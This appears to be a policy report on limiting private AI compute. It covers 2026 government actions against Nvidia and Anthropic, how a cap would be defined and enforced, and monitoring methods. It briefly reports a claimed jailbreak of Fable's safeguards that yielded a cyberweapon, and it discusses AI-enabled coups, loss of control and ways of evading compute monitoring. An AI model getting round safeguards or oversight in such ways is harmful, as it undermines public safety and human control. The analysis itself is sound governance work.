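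By July 2026, BIS had not added a company to the list since the previous October, the longest gap since 2008, according to research cited by S&P Global (2026). Favouritism could explain the delay, but so could a general reluctance to list any company. House Democrats are investigating the allegation, still unproven, that Nvidia holdings associated with the family of the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, affected his decisions.

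### The president and Nvidia's board

Huang resigned in November 2026 after reports of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. American officials suspected the executive of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. On 17 November Nvidia's chairman said the board did not intend to bring Huang back, but five days later the directors voted unanimously to reinstate him.

Trump had publicly urged Nvidia's directors to bring Jensen Huang back. NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026) quotes him saying in an interview, "I convinced them." Huang later testified that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). It is less certain that Trump joined the board's meeting by telephone, since IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call and Convinced Directors* notes that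 he said only that he had been represented there.

The directors may have had purely commercial reasons. Nvidia had lost about $1 trillion in market value, and Trump said the fall made the directors easier to persuade. The board said it was satisfied with Huang's candour and, after hearing from senior officials, confident that he posed no security risk. Yet ten days before the vote, the Attorney General had said investigators had not decided whether the Megaspeed executive was a spy.

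Trump also holds Nvidia shares, according to a Reuters report cited by Khaama Press' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention*. Huang told senators he had not known this and did not believe Trump expected anything in return (The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*).

No public evidence suggests that Trump threatened Nvidia's licences. He may not have needed to, because every Nvidia director knew that his administration decides which chips the company may sell to China. A permit system for domestic compute would put Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta in the same position, with their main business at stake instead of their foreign sales.

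### The letter to Anthropic

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

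Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company without public consultation. Commerce had sent such letters before, mostly about chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, such as China and Russia, yet it applied to every foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a foreigner's question exports anything, since the user never receives the model.

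The two sides disagree about the danger. David Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific reasons and that the technique found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Kessler told Congress that the government had relied on its own assessment, and he confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter.

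Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. That looks like selective punishment, but OpenAI also delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Sam Altman complained about "the government picking the customers" (CNA, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Commerce never published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had a real security concern and handled it badly or wanted to punish a company it disliked.

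Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. The letter may affect other developers for longer. A June executive order set up a voluntary procedure for showing new models to the government before release, and Kessler said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the procedure.

An order restricting chips would be easier to enforce than one restricting a model. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where officials can track physical goods. Chips are physical goods, so an official who wanted to pressure a developer could do so more effectively by restricting its access to chips than by restricting its models.

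### The Pentagon's terms

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The department demanded "all lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The department's chief information officer then ordered all Anthropic products removed from the department's systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains.

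A customer is entitled to reject a product that won't do what it needs, but extending the ban to contractors goes further because the developer loses other sales too. The limits Anthropic insisted on also resemble the safeguards that people worried about AI-enabled coups want developers to build in. A government that can punish a company for such limits can therefore weaken a check on its own power.

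Hegseth relied on two laws, and courts ruled differently on each. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation, finding that officials wanted to make "a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's intentions but held that the second law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

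National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the appeals court's reading could extend a law usually aimed at hostile or compromised suppliers to any American company whose terms of use hinder the military. Anthropic has challenged the ruling, and other federal agencies may still buy from it.

Anthropic could afford to refuse the administration because its defence contract was worth $200 million, less than 1% of the $30 billion in annualised revenue it had reached by the end of March. Refusing would have been harder if the administration had also been deciding whether to renew the company's permit to run chips.

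### The state's own computing power

A cap on companies could leave the government with the most computing power. American law sets no general ceiling on how much federal agencies may buy. Congress has to approve the money, but the sums are small for a large state. At Dylan Patel's price of $10–15 million per megawatt a year, using as much capacity as OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would cost $19–29 billion a year, or 2–3% of a defence budget of roughly $900 billion.

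The government could also rent the computing power that a cap frees up. At the end of 2025, a cap of 1 million H100e per developer would have freed 1.5 million H100e. If the Defense Department had rented all of it, it would have used 50% more than the cap allowed any developer, possibly under secret contracts that most legislators never see.

In an emergency, a US president might be able to move the government to the front of the queue for chips. The Defense Production Act, first passed in 1950, has let presidents require companies to fill defence orders before other customers' orders. Under such an order, a cloud company would have to make its AI customers wait. Seizing the data centres would be harder. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

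Some proposals for hard caps would bind governments too. Aguirre's limits apply to computation whoever performs it, and MIRI's treaty would require monitoring of large government clusters. Neither limits the total number of chips a state may own. Armies would also resist inspection, because military data centres hold some of a country's most closely guarded secrets. Representative Jayapal's charters and the other competition proposals are aimed at companies.

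Forethought's recommendation that no one person should control enough military AI to stage a coup may be more useful than a numerical limit on a state's compute. A state needs a lot of compute to defend itself against a company or another country, and the danger comes mainly from one leader being able to command all of it.

### Safeguards and their record

Sastry and colleagues want the law itself to limit what regulators can control and what information they can demand. They also suggest public consultation, whistleblower protection, inspectors general, regular reports and a right to go to court. Other licensing systems have used most of these, with mixed results.

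A number fixed in statute leaves officials less to bargain over. The 10% limit on bank takeovers has lasted since 1994, whereas Congress and the FCC repeatedly changed the limit on broadcasters to suit the companies it covered. But fixed numbers go out of date faster in computing than in banking. The federal programme that controls dangerous germs and toxins must review its list at least every two years, and Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing compute rules every year.

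Giving legislators access to licence records worked fairly well in the Nvidia case. Export law keeps these records confidential but lets congressional committees obtain them, and two committees led by the president's own party pursued the matter. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, had repeatedly said that he had seen no evidence that his chips were being diverted to China. Under oath in December, he told senators that he believed smugglers were taking them there. His general counsel contradicted parts of his account, according to lawmakers quoted in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). But this happened at least six months after BIS had approved the chips, and only because of a scandal. Publishing each licence soon after officials grant it would let outsiders notice favouritism earlier.

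Courts have protected companies less reliably. Anthropic waited nearly six months to win in California, and it still lost in Washington. Export law also exempts most licensing decisions from the usual rules for challenging a government agency in court.

Defending a licence can be expensive even for a company that keeps it. In 1972 President Nixon said privately that the Washington Post would have trouble renewing its television licences, and people with ties to him then challenged the licences of its two Florida stations. The Post kept both licences but spent more than $1 million on lawyers.

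Congress has sometimes separated regulators from officials with a stake in the result. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974. A similar split might not have helped Anthropic. Commerce, not the Pentagon, sent the June letter, but Hegseth applauded it, and both departments answer to the same president. A more independent agency might resist him better, although in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of several such agencies while they fought their dismissals.

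Expiry dates work when a power ends unless the legislature votes to keep it. In 2015 the approaching expiry of a surveillance law led Congress to end the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Expiry dates do less to limit national emergencies, which a US president can renew without a vote in Congress. One declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 40 years later.

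### Private deals without a law

Officials could still interfere with the owners of compute if it were left unregulated. Trump influenced Nvidia's board without a computing law. Hegseth used procurement law, and Lutnick used an export statute from 2018. In August 2025 the government negotiated a stake of nearly 10% in the chipmaker Intel. Deals like this follow no published standard, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill has little reason to challenge them in court.

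Rozenshtein therefore argues that if the federal government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should set the standards and the procedure. Anthropic wants something similar. Days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei had written that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. According to Mandiner, Representative Ted Lieu, who was promoting a bill on how AI companies should respond to dangerous incidents, said the Commerce Department had awkwardly resorted to an export law to hold back Anthropic's models.

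This is a good argument for a clear law but a weaker one for a cap. If Congress added a cap and left the secret letters and confidential licence records as they are, officials would have one more way to apply pressure. It would be stronger than the existing ones because a developer can survive without foreign customers or defence contracts but cannot operate without chips.

Much of the risk of abuse depends on how many separate decisions the law leaves to officials. If every data centre needed a licence, officials could trade approval for favours each time a company wanted to build. A single ceiling for every company, with no permits below it and no waivers above it, would give them far fewer chances to do this, though the largest companies would still lobby Congress to raise it.

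## What would a workable rule have to specify?

Even a single ceiling for every company would need several definitions. Suppose Congress passed a law saying only that no company may hold more than 10% of the world's AI computing power. No company could be sure it was complying, because the law wouldn't define "hold", "computing power" or the world total. Depending on which reasonable definitions were used, the ceiling would apply to Google and three other hyperscalers, to OpenAI, or to no AI developer at all.

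### Choosing the unit

FLOP is a suitable unit for limiting a single training run, but the law has to say which computation counts as part of the run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of technical ways to monitor AI chips, describes how developers could exploit a narrow definition. If the limit applied only to models on sale, a developer could train a large model above it, keep it private and use its answers to train a smaller one for customers. A developer could also give a finished model more training, which typically takes less than 1% of the original computation. Aguirre's proposal covers these cases by adding up all the computation behind a model's output. A developer that started from someone else's open-weight model would then need records that only the original developer has.

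A limit on holdings needs a common unit for different chips, such as H100e or TPP. The two give matching results for most current chips but not for chips that can't do 8-bit arithmetic. For those, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates H100e from the 16-bit speed instead. If such a chip performed 500 trillion 16-bit operations a second, it would count as 500 ÷ 1,979, or 0.25 H100e. Its TPP would be 500 × 16, or 8,000, which is half an H100's. TPP looks better for a law because it gives more weight to operations on longer numbers and exporters already have to calculate it.

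Both units measure capacity for training better than capacity for inference. Training speed usually depends mostly on how fast a chip does arithmetic, which is why Epoch AI considers its conversions most accurate for training. Inference, or running a model for users, often depends more on how fast the chip reads its memory, so two companies with the same H100e total could serve quite different numbers of people.

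An inspector could check a cap on megawatts by reading a meter. But on Epoch AI's assumptions, a megawatt can run about 690 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or enough of its newer GB200s to match about 1,210 H100s, so a company could increase its computing power by about 75% under the same cap by replacing old chips. The law would also have to say whether the cap covers cooling and other overheads. OpenAI's 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 would be equivalent to 1.74 million H100s if that figure excluded overheads, but just over 1 million if it included them. Epoch thinks it unlikely that overheads were included but can't rule it out.

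A rule can also combine units. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on clusters that had connections faster than 100 gigabits a second and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, about the 8-bit speed of 50,000 H100s. The connection test identifies clusters suited to training one large model. It would make little sense in a rule about millions of agents working separately, because they don't need fast links.

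### Two 10% caps compared

Suppose Congress measured computing power in H100e and capped each firm's ownership at 10% of the total sold. Vendors had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, so the limit would have been about 2 million. Google owned around 5 million by Epoch AI's estimate, Microsoft just under 3.5 million, Amazon roughly 2.5 million and Meta 2.3 million, so all four would have exceeded the limit. Oracle would have been under it, with just over 1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic owned almost nothing and could have kept renting without limit.

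These shares change little if the law counts only chips that are running, because installation delays reduce both the company's total and the world's. If chips take three months to install, Google had about 4 million of 16 million running chips worldwide, which is still 25%.

A cap on use would catch different companies, and the delay would matter much more. OpenAI's figure comes from its working data centres, so it stays the same while the world total changes. The table divides Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 by three possible totals:

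| Developer | Share of 20 million (all chips sold) | Share of 16 million (one-quarter delay) | Share of 12 million (two-quarter delay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8.7% | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Google DeepMind | 7.9% | 9.9% | 13.2% |
| Anthropic | 6.0% | 7.4% | 9.9% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 5.0% | 6.2% | 8.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 3.1% | 3.8% | 5.1% |

OpenAI would break the cap only if the world total were below 17.4 million H100e. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's share of operating compute was 10–15%, which would put it over the cap. But the estimate of OpenAI's own compute is also uncertain, and with a world total of 16 million, the 90% interval for its share runs from 7.8% to 13.7%. Anthropic would comply in all three columns, though in the last one by only 10,000 H100e.

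The table's figures for DeepMind are inconsistent, because a longer delay would also mean that fewer of Google's chips were running. If Google installs chips as quickly as everyone else, DeepMind's share is about 11.5% whatever the delay, because Google has 25% and Epoch guesses that DeepMind's part of Google's fleet is 46%. That guess is uncertain enough that the true share could be anywhere from 8% to 17%. DeepMind might therefore exceed the cap too, but OpenAI is probably the only independent developer that would.

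Congress could impose both caps. Under the ownership cap alone, OpenAI could rent from ten owners who each stayed under 10%. Under the use cap alone, Google could own a quarter of the world's chips as long as other companies ran enough of them.

### Affiliates, partners and long contracts

One chip can have several holders. Microsoft rents some chips from smaller cloud companies and then rents them to its own customers, so the owner, Microsoft and the customer could all appear to hold the same chip. A law could count the chip only toward the cap of whoever decides what runs on it, or count it toward each holder's cap.

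Ownership is also easy to rearrange. Outside investors will own part of Meta's planned Hyperion data centre, for example. At the end of 2025, Meta was only 300,000 H100e above the 10% line, and it could have got below it by moving that much capacity into a venture in which it held a minority stake. The Diffusion Rule's method of adding together the holdings of parents and subsidiaries would not count that capacity. The law would have to count chips that a company controls or has the right to use, whoever owns them.

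Compute is harder to assign when a firm's models run on a partner's cloud. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on its own chips, and Epoch thinks this may take up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI uses directly. Including that compute would raise OpenAI's total to about 2.2 million H100e and put OpenAI above 10% in every column of the table. A test based on revenue would exclude it, because OpenAI has received no share of Microsoft's income from these sales since April 2026. But the same test would count the chips that Anthropic's cloud partners use to sell access to Claude as Anthropic's, because Anthropic records the income from those sales and pays for the chips.

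Control is a better test if the fear is a secret project or a coup, since OpenAI cannot take Microsoft's chips away from customers and use them for research. If the fear is that one company's model shapes too many people's opinions, it doesn't matter who owns the chips, and the law should count the model wherever it runs.

Contracts can also move large amounts of compute overnight. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100 chips. A cap measured on 31 December would encourage developers to end such contracts on 30 December and restart them in January. Averaging compute over a quarter would prevent that, and cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour.

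### Training and inference

A cap on holdings should count training and inference together, because a developer can switch most of its chips between them. Counting only research and training would have cut OpenAI's total at the end of 2025 to around 870,000 H100 equivalents, well under 10%. Anthropic spent more than half its compute budget on research and training that year, so the two developers might have looked nearly equal even though OpenAI had almost 50% more chips.

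Officials would also need a way to tell training from inference. According to Ansari, software that monitors power use, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. However, nobody was trying to deceive the software, and the boundary between training and inference is blurring. A limit on single training runs would still need the distinction, because there is no other way to define a run.

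### A fixed number or a share?

A company can check whether it meets a fixed limit on chips from its own records, but to check a limit set as a share of all chips, it must also know how many everyone else has. Published totals change. If a correction raised the official count from 17 million to 18 million, OpenAI's share would fall from 10.3% to 9.7%, and it would comply with a 10% limit without changing its holdings. Epoch's April correction to its count of Oracle's chips was about that large.

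The government could solve this by publishing an official total and converting the share into a fixed amount of computing power that applies until the next count. It could require American companies to report their holdings, but Chinese companies probably would not cooperate. Their refusal would add little error, because they own about 5% of the total. If officials misjudged their holdings by half, the world total would be wrong by only about 2.5%.

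Growth causes a bigger problem. If the world's compute triples in a year and the limit stays at 10% of the old total, the limit will equal only 3.3% of the new total by December. A company that started the year with 4% and grew at the same rate as the total would break the law. Updating the limit every quarter would keep it from falling below about 7.6%. Congress could write the formula into the statute, which would leave officials little to bargain over except the count of the world's compute.

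### Exemptions

Small holders are easy to exempt. A reporting duty that starts at, say, 10,000 H100e would spare nearly every university and startup without anyone having to ask how they use their chips.

Exemptions for particular uses can free the largest companies from a cap. If Congress copied the chip-rental rule's exemption for recommender systems, the cap might exclude half of Meta's chips, according to outside estimates for mid-2025. Meta's share would fall from 11% to under 6% without the company selling any chips. If recommenders now use only a third of its chips, its share would still fall below 8%.

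Cloud companies would surely ask for an exemption for chips they rent to others. Google says about half of the computing power it uses for AI goes to its cloud business, so even with the exemption it would remain slightly over the limit, at around 12%. Amazon would probably fall below the limit, since the chips Anthropic uses at Project Rainier account for most of its excess. The exemption would also require inspectors to check how companies use their chips, which a plain ownership cap would not.

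The most consequential exemption may be one for the government itself, since private companies would then be the only holders under a limit.

### What happens above the line

If a 10% ownership cap had taken effect at the end of 2025, Google would have had to sell the equivalent of about 3 million H100 chips, Microsoft 1.5 million, Amazon 500,000 and Meta 300,000. Together, that is more than a quarter of the world's AI compute, and few buyers could afford it.

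A ban on further purchases would work almost as fast. If Google bought nothing while everybody else's compute tripled, it would have 5 million of 50 million H100e after a year, or 10%. Its customers would keep their service, although Google would fall behind on newer chips. The ban works only while total compute grows this quickly, and if growth stopped, a company above the limit would stay above it.

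OpenAI would have to adjust less under a use cap. If the world total is 16 million H100e, it was over the cap by 143,000 and could let some rental contracts expire. If the total is 12 million, it would have to give up more than half a million. The law would need to allow time for that, or ChatGPT could slow down for users as soon as an official recount lowered the total.

Fines would have to exceed the margin a developer earns on its computing power, or the developer would treat them as a cost of business. By Dylan Patel's figures and Epoch's rate of 865 H100 equivalents per megawatt, Anthropic's margin has reached $40,000 to $46,000 a year for each H100 equivalent.

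### Checking compliance

Ansari rates 20 methods of monitoring and enforcement on a four-level scale, from deployable now to speculative. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, not the results of tests. These are the methods most relevant to a limit:

| Method | Ansari's rating | Main gap | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs and trade data | Deployable now | Rarely shows the final holder | Low |
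| Cloud billing records | Deployable now | Misses chips that companies run for themselves | Shows how much each customer computes, and when |
| Customer identity checks | Near-term | A customer can spread work across several clouds | Records owners, key staff and stated purpose |
| Chip registry | Near-term | Doesn't show what a chip is doing | Gives officials a list of everyone who holds compute |
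| Location checks by software | Near-term | Doesn't show who is renting the chip | Can reveal sensitive sites |
| Power and heat data | Deployable now for rough detection | Confuses AI with other heavy computing | Low for customers |
| On-site inspection | Deployable now | Needs many inspectors and isn't continuous | Can expose trade secrets |
| Meters built into chips | Needs research and development | Owners may tamper with the chip | Depends on what the meter reports |

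An ownership cap would rely mainly on reports from chip sellers. Epoch AI has to infer who bought what, because companies rarely disclose their purchases. A legal duty to report sales would replace most of that guesswork. Nvidia often sells through server manufacturers, though, so the duty would have to cover every sale until the chip reaches the data centre that installs it.

A registry could do this by giving every advanced chip a number and recording each transfer until the chip is scrapped. Fewer than two dozen factories made the relevant kinds of chip in 2023, so officials could start registering chips there. Congress has so far considered a much narrower measure. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* explains that the bill would make chipmakers report credible information about diversion to restricted buyers, but not ordinary sales.

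A use cap depends more on cloud companies. They already record chip-hours, types of chip and network traffic, mostly for billing and fraud detection. But no cloud company can see what its customers rent elsewhere. Ansari cites a calculation that a developer could have hidden the training of BLOOM, an open-weight model that took about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, by splitting it into 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP each. To catch this, some agency would have to add up each customer's use across all clouds, and its database would show which developers were preparing a large project. Cloud companies could at least limit their reports to chip-hours and leave out customers' code and data.

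The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system for large training runs in which the developer first notifies its government, and the cloud company checks that notice before providing the chips. The board considers this technically feasible but does not address the politics.

Location checks work by timing. A server at a known location sends the chip a coded challenge, and the chip signs a reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers narrows down the chip's location. Someone cheating can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer than it is. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

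At the end of November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its tracking tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, probably no more than 2% of the computing power Nvidia has sold. The Chip Security Act would go further and accept inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chip as proof of location, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could comply, despite its trade association's objections. Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

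The bill's drafters tried to limit its risks to privacy and security. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, quotes a clause saying the bill does not require a kill switch or a geofence, a mechanism that disables a chip outside a permitted area. Officials would therefore learn that a chip had moved but could not turn it off. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to put the bill into the annual defence package, but Congress had yet to pass it. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 under which each advanced chip would have to verify a licence before it could connect.

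Even perfect location data would not show whether OpenAI or a hospital was using a chip in Virginia. Power data have a similar limit. A large data centre is hard to hide from the electricity company or an infrared satellite, but a climate simulation can draw as much power as a training run, and Ansari found no published error rate for telling them apart. These methods are most useful for finding undeclared sites, where an inspector can then count the chips.

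Inspectors are scarce. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, BIS, which enforces the export controls, has so few resources that stopping smugglers has been almost impossible. That is a practical argument for a high domestic limit, which would cover only a few very large companies and need fewer inspections than a worldwide search for smuggled chips.

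Meters inside chips could count operations directly. Nvidia's H100s already have counters that track their work, but Nvidia did not design them to stop an owner from falsifying the counts. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough chips have them. The experts the UN board consulted disagree even more widely. Some say it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others say it is impossible.

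Some loss of privacy may be avoidable. The UN board suggests tamper-detecting devices that record how much power chips draw and how much data they exchange, but not what they are computing. Inspectors might then spot a large training run without reading a customer's files. But the more a device conceals, the less evidence inspectors get, and Ansari doubts that better engineering can remove that conflict entirely.

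The methods that are ready or nearly ready are quite well suited to a cap on ownership and fairly well suited to a cap on use, but poorly suited to a FLOP limit on secret training runs. Ansari advises governments to pay for the missing technology before passing laws that depend on it.

### Matching the rule to the harm

A cap can be perfectly enforceable and still limit the wrong thing. For each harm, the table gives the quantity that a rule would have to limit and the kind of rule that fits it best:

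| Harm | Quantity to limit | Best-fitting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign money | Dollars, and donors' ability to stay anonymous | Disclosure and campaign finance law |
| Mass persuasion by outside groups | Fake accounts and undisclosed chatbots | Conduct rules for platforms and campaigns |
| Slanted information | The share of the public that relies on one provider | Audits, disclosure and a choice of assistants |
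| AI-enabled coup | One person's advantage over everyone who could resist | Access and conduct rules, possibly with a cap on use |
| Loss of control | Total computation in training and in running a system | A limit on compute, for every holder |

A mass persuasion campaign might need 2,000 chips at most. A 10% cap on use would allow each holder 1.6 million of the world's 16 million H100e, which is 800 times as many. A law requiring campaigns to tell voters when they are talking to an AI would apply however many chips a campaign used.

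If the concern is slanted information, the number of users is a better measure than H100e. The EU already uses it to decide which platforms have the strictest duties. Capping a firm's share of users would be much harsher, because a popular assistant would have to turn people away. Audits and letting people choose their default assistant would interfere less and wouldn't require anyone to measure the world's computing power.

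A coup depends on how far the leading developer is ahead of everyone else, which its share of the world's compute measures poorly. Congress could instead forbid any developer from using more than twice as much compute as its largest independent rival. At the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.1 times as much as DeepMind, so no developer would have broken the rule, and officials would have had to measure only two companies instead of the whole world. But the leader could raise its own limit by helping a friendly rival grow. The rule also wouldn't stop an executive from secretly using most of his company's chips. To prevent that, the developer would have to log who inside the company used how much compute, and let outsiders see the log.

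Loss of control is the only risk that calls for a limit on compute as the main rule, and a cap on each holder's share is the wrong kind of limit for it. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, a company with 1.6 million H100 equivalents could reach Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 18 days, and so could nine others of the same size. The limit would have to apply to each run and each running system, including the government's. Since chips cannot yet reliably report what they are computing, Scher and colleagues would begin by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the data centres.
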